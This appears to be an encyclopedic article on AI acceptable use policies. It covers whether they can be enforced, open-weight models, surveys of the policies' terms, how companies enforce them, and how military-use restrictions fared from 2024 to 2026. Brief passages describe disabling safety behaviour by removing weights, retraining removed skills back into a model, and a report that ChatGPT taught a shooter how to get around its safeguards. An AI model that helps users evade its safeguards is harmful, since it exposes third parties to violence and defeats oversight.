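# Critiques of AI acceptable use policies as self-regulation by contract

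## What an acceptable use policy is and how far a contract can bind

An acceptable use policy is an AI developer's binding list of things that users may not do with its model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each publish one. A typical policy prohibits fraud, harassment, malware, invasions of privacy and the sexual abuse of children, and some developers also prohibit generally lawful activities, such as political campaigning. A user who violates the policy breaks a contract with the developer, but does not necessarily break the law. The developer can respond by limiting the user's queries or closing the account.

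Acceptable use policies are much older than AI. Schools, employers, websites and cloud providers write them. Public libraries have them for their computers, and some now forbid patrons to print untraceable guns on the library's 3D printer. AI has widened the range of conduct that a policy has to cover. A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, can in principle produce any kind of content, so its developer has to guess at misuse across much of human activity.

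Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found that they put their binding restrictions in different kinds of document. Midjourney, an image generator, and ElevenLabs, a speech generator, put theirs in the terms of service that users accept when they sign up. Google and Stability AI keep a standalone policy, which binds users because the terms they accept refer to it. Meta puts its restrictions in the licence for its downloadable Llama models. This is a behavioural licence, which permits people to use the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, on condition that they avoid listed uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), a standard set of restrictions that developers can copy. The choice of document matters a great deal because terms of service control access to something the company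 runs, whereas a licence is meant to control a file that the user already has.

Two other kinds of document are easily confused with an acceptable use policy. A model card describes a model, including the uses its developer did not intend, but it is not a contract. Microsoft's card for its Phi-2 model listed production use without prior evaluation as out of scope, but the model's MIT licence has no use restrictions, so a firm that ignored the card did not breach the licence. A model behaviour policy governs the model rather than the user. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or puts a filter in front of it, often to enforce the acceptable use policy, but the two match only loosely. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice that their developers'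 policies restricted.

Lawyers call it private ordering when private parties use contracts and licences to set rules that a legislature or regulator might have set. A supply agreement negotiated between two firms is an example. An acceptable use policy is more one-sided because it is normally a standard-form contract, which one side writes and the other accepts without negotiation. Large customers can sometimes bargain for their own terms, but individuals cannot.

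Governments now rely on these private rules. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies but, as Klyman points out, doesn't require them to enforce those policies. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to put a hidden marker in AI-generated content and to require licensees by contract to preserve it. A developer that learns a licensee is removing the marker must revoke the licence within 96 hours. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models might harm people's rights in areas such as housing and criminal justice, Meta cited its Llama 2 policy as part of its answer.

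Critics make five charges against AI acceptable use policies: companies rewrite the rules at will, enforce them out of public view, answer to nobody outside the company for what the rules contain, cannot apply them to models that people have downloaded, and drop them when a large enough customer objects. The charge about downloaded models is mostly legal and technical. It depends on whether a court would enforce these terms against anybody, a question that comes before all the others.

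### Whether the terms bind anyone

As of 2025 there was almost no case law on enforcing AI developers' terms of use. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, knew of no developer that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over its terms. Stability AI had occasion to sue. The licence for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, forbids users to harass or disparage people, yet large numbers of people used the model to make sexual images of real women without their consent. The company sued none of them. Cost cannot fully explain the lack of lawsuits, because some of the companies concerned are among the richest in the world. Henderson and Lemley suspect that the legal case is weak, and they explain why under American law.

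The first question is whether a contract exists at all, and here the developers do fairly well. American courts require little more than that a website show its terms conspicuously. Terms bind a user who has to tick a box to agree, but not if they are merely posted somewhere on the site. A sign-in page with a notice next to the button falls somewhere in between. The main AI services meet this standard or easily could. Gaps remain in less typical cases, such as use without an account. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in, because Meta's terms did not apply to someone who was not using an account. OpenAI was offering a version of ChatGPT without a login that same year.

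A contract does not depend on copyright, but it binds only the people who made it. Copyright holds against everyone, and open-source software relies on this. The programmer owns the code and lets others copy it on certain conditions. Anyone who breaks those conditions when copying it infringes the copyright, even if they have never dealt with the programmer. Behavioural licences use the same technique, but it works only if the developer owns a copyright in the weights.

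Henderson and Lemley think that copyright does not protect model weights in most cases. Copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes methods of operation and other purely functional things, which is roughly what weights are. A respectable counter-argument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, and weights have no such original.

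Other intellectual property claims look no stronger. A developer might claim its training data as a creative compilation, but it usually gathered that data from other people by automated means, and the United States has no separate right in databases. The software that runs a model probably does qualify for copyright, but users can swap it for another program. A developer could also argue that its weights contain stored copies of works it owns, but authors and publishers have been making the same argument against AI companies in court, and no AI company will want to strengthen their case.

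If a user agreed to the terms but the developer has no copyright, the developer can still sue for breach of contract under state law. It then faces preemption, the doctrine that federal copyright law displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Preemption can defeat a claim even over material that copyright does not protect. Congress left facts and ideas free for anyone to copy, and that freedom would mean little if a company could remove it by contract.

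Courts generally ask whether the contract claim involves some "extra element" beyond copying, and they disagree about what counts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that the agreement itself was enough, which saves nearly every contract. The Second Circuit, in New York, disagreed in 2022, in a case where the lyrics website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the songs, and the court found that its contract claim was in substance an attempt to control copying. Under a second version of the doctrine, courts ask whether the contract obstructs the purposes of copyright law. Judge William Alsup applied this version in California in 2024, when the social network X sued over the scraping of public posts. He distinguished a bargain between two sophisticated parties from "a massive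 regime of adhesive terms", which an acceptable use policy resembles much more closely.

What the clause forbids therefore matters as much as where the developer sues. Many developers forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competing one. The usual target is distillation, in which someone collects a strong model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Henderson and Lemley expect these clauses to be the hardest to enforce. The facts closely resemble those in the Genius case, because the developer wants to control how people copy and reuse outputs it does not own. Antitrust law is another obstacle, and California voids non-compete agreements as a matter of public policy. Judges may also notice that the same companies defend their own scraping of the web as fair use.

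In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, of covertly distilling Anthropic's model to build its own Kimi K3. The OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) describes the allegations as theft of intellectual property and breach of export controls. The government was therefore invoking public law in a dispute that Anthropic's terms of service also cover.

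Responsible-use clauses, such as those against fraud, impersonation or malicious code, stand a better chance. A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy and reputation, and a court could well see that as an element beyond copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the organisers of a disinformation campaign that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that it objected only to what the campaign did with the text, not to the copying. The argument might succeed, though a court that followed Alsup closely could still reject it. Vague clauses would be harder to defend, as would clauses that are really about copying. Midjourney's terms once warned users who infringed other people's intellectual property that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You", and a suit on that clause would closely resemble the Genius case.

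The clauses most likely to hold up in court are the ones that developers have the least commercial reason to enforce, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that contracts will protect the public. A developer that wins might also recover little, because a company that disclaims ownership of its outputs will struggle to show what a misuse cost it. It cannot easily rely on the federal anti-hacking statute either, because under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, a person with lawful access to a site does not commit an offence merely by breaking its rules. Henderson and Lemley present these conclusions as predictions. They accept that some narrow terms could bind a user who really did agree to them, particularly in courts that follow *ProCD*.

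### When the model is a file

Most of this law rarely matters for a model that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can close an account without going to court. It loses that control once it publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model at home or in a rented data centre, and the developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers. Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, add that a company hosting its model can update its filters when a new kind of abuse appears, while developers of open models do not monitor or update the system once it is in users' hands.

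The developer is left with its licence, which is weakest against people who received the model from someone else. Users routinely upload copies of open models with the terms altered or missing. A person who downloads such a copy has agreed to nothing, and without a copyright in the weights, the developer has no claim against whoever holds the file. Meta faced a similar problem in 2023, when its first Llama model spread beyond the people it had approved. It sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. Klyman reports a further objection to the RAIL family of licences, which is that they do not require a licensee to enforce the restrictions against the next recipient, and the developer cannot sue that recipient itself. This objection would hold even if the copyright problem disappeared.

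Technical safeguards do not fill the gap. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing the weights, but whoever holds the weights can alter them. In one experiment that Henderson and Lemley cite, researchers disabled a model's safety behaviour by removing about three per cent of its weights. Neumann and Jones propose moving the safeguards into small separate models that screen prompts and answers. If a user failed to keep these screens up to date, the licence would lapse and the main model would stop working. But somebody who controls the whole system can presumably also remove the part that checks for updates.

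Defenders of the licences reasonably reply that most users are not trying to evade the terms. Klyman expects companies to comply with the terms of open models, even if the developer's legal claim is doubtful, because their lawyers will want to avoid the risk. Henderson and Lemley largely agree, because a firm may prefer obeying a term to winning an expensive lawsuit over it. They also cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts even where the law would not enforce them. Terms can also establish what a profession regards as normal. By 2024, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, carried Meta's Llama 2 licence, and machine learning researchers tend to describe breaking such terms as theft.

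This effect is real and probably accounts for most of what behavioural licences achieve. It works on hospitals, banks and software firms, which other laws and their own reputations already restrain. Deference can also deter people whose work is useful. The policy for Llama 3.2 bars users from intentionally circumventing safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who do so to test them. That clause will make careful academics hesitate without deterring criminals, who will not read it.

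### One scam by three routes

An example makes the differences easier to see. A fraudster finds a recording of a young man online, clones his voice and phones his mother, asking her to send money immediately.

In the simplest version, the fraudster uses the developer's own website, where he formed a contract by opening an account and accepting the terms. ElevenLabs forbids customers to "trick or mislead us or other users", a clause that Klyman thinks may be aimed at voice-cloning scams. Read literally, the clause does not protect the mother, because she is not a user. But every policy in Klyman's study also bans illegal content, and fraud is illegal. The developer has the recording the fraudster uploaded and the script he typed, but it does not hear the telephone call, so it has to spot the scheme from its own records or wait for a complaint. It can then close the account without asking a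 court. In January 2024 OpenAI closed the account of the maker of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for the US presidency. The fraudster may well come back under another name. The mother has no contract with anyone involved, so she has to go to the police or sue for fraud.

A customer may instead rent the same model from a cloud company that resells it. The customer accepts the cloud company's terms and may never see the developer's. The cloud company has its own agreement with the developer, which often includes use restrictions, but outsiders cannot tell how closely these match the published policy. Because the traffic runs through the reseller's machines, the reseller is the one placed to notice a breach and cut the customer off. The developer can only press the reseller to act. Enforcement depends on whether the reseller looks for breaches of the developer's rules. A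 large platform may carry models from half a dozen developers, each with a different policy, and would need separate filters to enforce them all. Klyman found little evidence that resellers had built such filters.

Finally, he downloads an open voice model and runs it on his own computer. If he took it from the developer's official page, he probably clicked to accept a licence. If he took it from another user's upload, he may have accepted nothing. In either case, only the fraudster can see what he generates. If the police caught him, the developer could in theory sue for breach of the licence, with the difficulties described above, but by then the criminal law would have dealt with him. Public authorities have acted where developers did not. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without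 their consent. The suit was brought under California's unfair competition law, which applies regardless of the terms of any model licence.

### Open models in late 2026

The third route matters more as downloadable models improve, and they are now very good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match the scores of the best proprietary models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at a little over four months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer in hacking, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A developer that keeps its weights private and polices its service well can therefore delay a determined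 misuser's access to a comparable model only by months.

The licences on these models vary. Mistral released Mixtral, and xAI released Grok-1, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with no restrictions on use. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026 under its own licence. TechInformed reported that this licence allows other companies to run the model on their own machines, though the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls it restrictive. No model with a behavioural licence is open source in the strict sense, because the standard definition rules out discrimination against any field of endeavour, and a list of forbidden uses discriminates in this way.

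Moonshot also tried to limit K3.1 Pro in a way that does not depend on a licence. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company measured how well the model could write working exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in software, and deliberately weakened that ability. A limit of this kind is part of the model itself, so it applies both to someone who found the model on an obscure website and to a company that signed a contract for it, and Moonshot does not have to monitor or sue anyone for it to work.

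However, people who hold the weights can train the missing skills back in, and Henderson and Lemley knew of no reliable way to stop them. Moonshot alone also decided which skills to remove and how much. It published its figures in a launch post about ten days before the weights were due to be released, and Maier observed that nobody outside the company could check them until then.

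## What surveys of the policies and their enforcement found

Developers also decide alone what their acceptable use policies prohibit. Since early 2023, four groups of researchers have collected these policies, or the related terms of service, and counted what they contain. The texts are public, so they are the easiest part of the system to study. Information about enforcement is much scarcer, and most comes from the companies.

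### What the policies prohibit

Klyman coded by hand the 30 policies he collected by April 2024. He listed every distinct prohibited use he found, 127 in all, then reread each policy line by line to see which of them it named. Misinformation and harassment were the most common, each named in 26 policies. Only 21 policies explicitly mentioned harm to children or child sexual abuse material, 7 mentioned weapons, and 4 mentioned content that promotes eating disorders. Klyman suggests that misinformation ranks so high because some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to estimates of harm.

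These counts measure wording, because Klyman recorded a prohibition only where a policy used nearly identical language. A policy that never mentions child abuse material still forbids it through its general ban on illegal content. The gaps matter more for lawful conduct, which that ban doesn't cover. Nine startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, explicitly prohibited political uses such as campaigning and lobbying. Amazon, Google and Meta did not, so a campaign consultant turned away by one company could go to another.

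The policies also differ greatly in how many uses they prohibit. Anthropic's listed 69, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed 6. Developers that keep their weights private averaged 20 prohibited uses, and developers of open models averaged 24.5, even though open developers have the least power to enforce their policies. Klyman offers several explanations. Many open developers copy the long standard list in the RAIL licences, and the average excludes those with no policy. A prohibition is also less of a burden to a developer that can't enforce it. But the policies vary so widely within each group that, with only 30 developers, the gap may be due to chance.

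Some rules in these documents come from governments. Baidu and DeepSeek forbade users to generate content "subverting state power" or damaging the honour of the state, and both took this language from Chinese government guidance. Klyman found that other developers write their policies without input from users or outside partners. In one experiment, researchers surveyed Americans about how a language model should behave and used the answers to train an Anthropic model, which gave the public some influence over the model's behaviour but none over the contract.

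### Who carries the risk

Edwards and colleagues conducted the earliest survey, which covered 13 services as they stood in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) summarise its finding that providers assigned the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content unconditionally to the user. The providers kept wide discretion over punishment. Midjourney wrote in its terms at the time, "We are not a democracy," and warned that rule-breakers could lose access.

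Edwards and colleagues called this pattern a "platformisation paradigm". Around 2000, American and European law shielded companies that host other people's material from liability for it, provided they removed unlawful material once notified. Hosts received this immunity because they had not made the material and could not check all of it in advance. AI developers have adopted the same posture. They accept takedown notices, ban repeat offenders and hold the user responsible for the rest, as though they too were neutral intermediaries. The comparison is weak, because a chatbot's user supplies only a prompt and the developer's model generates the answer. In Europe, the Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires hosts to publish clear terms, enforce them fairly and give reasons for their decisions. It is doubtful whether a model on its own counts as a host, so a developer may act like a platform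 without owing its users these protections.

Pandit and colleagues, most of them at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, examined whether the pattern had lasted. They studied the consumer terms that six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat) applied to a user in the EU on 6 November 2025. Two people read each service's terms and answered 59 questions about them. All six services made the user solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and none accepted liability for outputs.

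Holding users responsible for their inputs is easy to defend, since they choose them. Outputs also depend on the training data, the model and the hidden instructions that the company adds to each prompt, none of which the user controls. Pandit and colleagues point out that a user who gets a prohibited answer can only reword the request and hope for a different answer. They cite the case of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After it was used to make sexual images of children, X repeated that only users were responsible for outputs. Klyman adds that it may make sense to blame a user who sets out to spread material encouraging self-harm, but not a vulnerable person who asks a chatbot for help and receives such material.

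The terms are also hard to read, even for people who study them. The AI Accountability Lab's project website, *Terms of (Ab)Use*, lists seven documents that together make up the terms for ChatGPT. Across the six services, only one of the two readers reported a piece of information in 57 cases, and the two reported different things in 29. A colleague with experience of legal terms had to settle each case.

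The largest survey, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), is American and covers 86 products. The selection started from a venture capital firm's list of the most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow. Newman and Sawicki's assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025, so the survey describes slightly older terms than the Dublin one, although it was published in August 2026. It covers the rest of the contract more than the lists of forbidden uses.

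The terms of 75 of the 86 products required users to indemnify the provider, which means covering its costs if somebody else makes a claim against it. A breach of the terms could trigger this duty in 64 of them, and merely using the service could trigger it in 60. Only two providers, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promised in some circumstances to indemnify the user if an output infringed copyright. The terms of 72 products also fixed or capped the damages a user could recover from the provider, in one case at $50.

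Newman and Sawicki found AI companies somewhat less aggressive than other online businesses in requiring private arbitration. Just over half of the AI terms required it, compared with about two-thirds in an earlier study of online contracts generally. Newman and Sawicki also accept that it may be unfair to make a provider pay when a user has deliberately evaded its safeguards. But an indemnity that any use of the service can trigger covers far more than deliberate misuse. It makes the acceptable use policy part of a system for moving costs to the user, whatever else the policy does.

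### How the rules change

Normally, neither side can change a contract without the other's consent. Under a unilateral revision clause, the user agrees at the outset to accept future versions. The company posts a new text, and users accept it by continuing to use the service after it takes effect. A user who dislikes the change can leave. Where the acceptable use policy is a separate page that the terms refer to, the company can rewrite the list of forbidden uses without changing the main contract.

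Newman and Sawicki found clauses allowing one side to change the terms alone in 83 of their 86 products, and 76 expressly gave this power only to the provider. In 47, the provider did not have to give meaningful notice. The video generator Vidnoz reserved the right to update its terms "without prior notice". Other companies promised only to change the date at the top of the page, which informs only users who check it. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of chatbots that people use for romantic companionship, found that Grok's terms also required only a new "Effective Date" as notice to users outside certain regions.

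Pandit and colleagues found better practice among the six large services they studied, all of which promised European consumers 30 days to accept new terms or leave. The providers' size and strict EU consumer law probably both contribute to the difference. However, the 30 days applied only to the terms, and all six companies could change the service itself, including the model, without warning. A developer can therefore change what its model refuses through training without changing the published policy.

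American courts usually enforce revision clauses, especially if the company has to give some notice, but a few judges object. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that one company's power to rewrite its terms made its arbitration agreement illusory. In the EU, a standard consumer term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues think current AI terms may well fail this test. The US Federal Trade Commission warned AI companies in February 2024 that changing their terms quietly and retroactively could be unfair or deceptive. The warning was about companies loosening their promises about personal data, so it has little bearing on changes to a list of forbidden uses.

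Open Terms Archive, an outside project that saves successive versions of online terms, began a collection for generative AI in October 2023. According to *The Governance of Intimacy*, most of the romantic chatbot platforms did not offer earlier versions of their policies. If a company closes a user's account, the user may therefore struggle to show what the rule was on the day of the supposed offence. According to Pandit and colleagues' summary of *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), the privacy policies of the 11 providers it tracked grew longer and vaguer over time.

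Developers have a reasonable case for some power to revise their policies. They have to guess at misuse in advance, so a policy that needed each user's fresh consent to change would soon be out of date. Revision can also give users more freedom. In July 2024 Meta changed its licence to let people use Llama 3.1's outputs to improve other models, which Klyman thinks may have been an attempt to gain market share. But the same power lets a company drop a restriction that protects third parties, as OpenAI did in January 2024 when it deleted its ban on military use. Those third parties never agreed to the contract, and no revision clause gives them notice.

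### What outsiders can learn about enforcement

A survey of policy texts shows which uses companies reserve the right to punish. It cannot measure how often people attempt those uses, how many of them the companies catch, or whether companies treat large customers and students alike. It also misses private agreements. Newman and Sawicki excluded four business products because the providers rely heavily on nonpublic documents. Klyman has proposed studying actual use by asking people to donate their chat logs, but the companies hold nearly all of the relevant data.

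Developers disclose little about how they enforce their policies. In 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores developers on what they publish, examined ten leading companies. All ten published their rules on use, but, as Klyman reports, only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification when they did. By May 2024 the index covered 14 developers, and 10 disclosed at least some general information about enforcement. Eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave reasons. These are counts of disclosure, so a company that said it had no appeals process would still be among the eight.

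In the 2024 round, Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. It may have acted against misuse under other rules, but if so, the published policy was a poor guide to how the company worked. Klyman contrasts this with social media companies, which regularly report on how they enforce their terms, and raises the possibility that some AI policies are mainly public relations.

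The terms from November 2025 are not much more informative. All six services that Pandit and colleagues studied said they used automated filtering or detection but did not explain how it worked. All six threatened suspension or termination, but none said which violations would lead to suspension and which to termination. Four offered some form of human intervention in these decisions. Mistral's terms also prohibited the customer from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it, which could keep the public from learning of a failure.

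The public rarely sees individual enforcement decisions, but one was reported after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Police alleged that an 18-year-old killed eight people there in February 2026 and injured about 25 before dying by suicide. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

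In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described how the company had handled the user's account. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. They found a violation and the company closed the account, but they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it were discovered today. The ban had not kept the person off ChatGPT, and OpenAI found a second account only after the suspect's name became public.

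This policy was more than public relations, since the company looked for violations, found one and applied the penalty in its contract. But closing an account only ends the company's relationship with the user, and does nothing to protect the people that user might hurt. OpenAI decided separately whether to warn anybody, using a threshold that it had set itself and later changed. It is still hard to say whether the reviewers' choice was unreasonable. That depends partly on what they read and partly on how many similar accounts they saw that month. Most of the owners of those accounts presumably never hurt anyone.

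The dispute has since moved into the courts, where plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. British Columbia also sued the company over its failure to notify the authorities, according to a September report (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Some of the conversations became public that month through an American journalist. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that the journalist had learned that ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, and was still waiting for answers from the company. If that is right, ChatGPT helped a user break the policy it was supposed to help enforce.

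In April 2026, between the letter and the lawsuits, OpenAI described its system more fully in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI says that software flags accounts, trained staff read the flagged conversations in context, and the company can also ban a user's other accounts. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against a ban, and the company reviews the appeal itself. The statement contains no figures for flagged accounts, bans, successful appeals or referrals to the police, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it bans too many people or too few.

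### The case against stricter enforcement

To catch more dangerous users, developers will have to examine more private conversations, so the demand that companies act sooner conflicts with the demand that they stop reading people's chats. Klyman warns that close monitoring could lead to privacy breaches if a company protects its data poorly. O'Leary's letter also cites the privacy of the "vast majority" of users who do nothing wrong. OpenAI's newer criteria allow it to report someone who has not mentioned a target, a means or a time. This may prevent an attack, but it will probably also send the police to people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

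Strict enforcement would also stop useful work, because the policies prohibit whole categories of activity with few exceptions. Meta's policy for Llama 2 barred uses related to operating heavy machinery where these risked injury, but did not define "heavy machinery". Klyman thinks a robotics company could plausibly have broken this rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Five of the policies he read restricted content about illegal drugs. Read strictly, those rules could hamper dealers but also charities that advise drug users on how to reduce the danger.

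Like the Llama 3.2 policy, many others forbid tests that safety researchers need to run. In Pandit and colleagues' study, every service except Google's explicitly prohibited jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards. Klyman cites work by Longpre and colleagues, which found that none of seven major developers offered researchers a comprehensive exemption. A researcher could lose an account for finding a flaw that the company would want to know about. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such work to be protected.

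Some developers release research models with no acceptable use policy, which avoids deterring such tests, and others invite reports of flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) identified 48 vendors whose bug bounty or disclosure policies explicitly mention AI vulnerabilities. However, an invitation to report flaws does not by itself protect the account of someone who had to break the rules to find one.

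## How military restrictions fared, 2024 to 2026

Three large developers relaxed their rules against military use between January 2024 and February 2025. In 2026 the US government blacklisted a fourth, Anthropic, after it refused to drop two restrictions. Lawsuits have since exposed some of the terms and negotiations, which companies normally keep private. These cases are therefore the best available evidence on whether developers abandon their policies when a large enough customer objects.

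### Three early reversals

Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" use. The company then deleted those words but kept a narrower rule against using its service to "develop or use weapons". It said it wanted simpler rules that were easier to apply, and that some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, fitted its mission. The new rule did not ban much of the other work armies want help with, such as logistics, translation and intelligence analysis.

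Meta kept the wording of its Llama policy, which prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but in November 2024 it announced an exception for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that the spread of American open models would benefit the security and economy of the United States and its allies.

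Google's promise was a statement of principles about what the company itself would build, so no customer had agreed to it or could breach it. It ruled out surveillance that violated international norms and any technology meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In February 2025 Google replaced these pledges with a commitment to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

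None of the three companies said a customer had demanded the change. But by July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* presents the OpenAI and Google reversals as a retreat from the industry's earlier commitments. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but it also fits the companies' stated view that democratic governments should have good AI. In Anthropic's case, there is a written record of the customer's demand.

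### Anthropic's two limits

The July 2025 contracts paid for prototypes. Anthropic's was an Other Transaction agreement, a flexible government contract outside the standard procurement rules, according to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). The military was already using Claude under a special usage policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select and attack targets by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking those requests.

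In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all of its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. His memo ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

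Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Having to call a supplier during an operation would be a real problem for a commander, even if the supplier's limits were sensible.

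Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from government systems on national security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

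### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted the deal was "rushed". The extracts OpenAI published permitted any lawful use and referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

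The deal provoked a backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the top app in Apple's App Store. On 2 March Altman announced an amendment barring the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

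Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, doubts that terms like these can restrain a government. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's limits depend on laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets, so the Pentagon largely decides what they forbid. OpenAI says its contract refers to the law as it stands today, which might prevent a looser law passed later from expanding what the contract permits, but would do much less to prevent government lawyers from reinterpreting the current law.

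The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. If an analyst has the model summarise a large batch of foreign messages, and the summary names Americans who wrote to the people under investigation, the Pentagon could call this an incidental result of foreign intelligence work. Tillipman warns that this exception could make the restriction ineffective unless the contract defines "domestic surveillance" to include such results.

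A supplier would find it hard to stop even a clear breach. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep performing and claim money afterwards. The statute governing that process doesn't apply to Other Transaction agreements, where a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI has not disclosed which kind of contract it signed. A supplier might be able to terminate the agreement, but by then the military would already have used the model. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

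The developer may not be a party to the contract that governs the military's use of its model. Claude reached classified networks through a system built by Palantir, a defence software company, so the terms were split between Palantir's agreement with the Pentagon and its agreement with Anthropic, which can carry different rights and remedies. According to The Intercept, Amodei was asked whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

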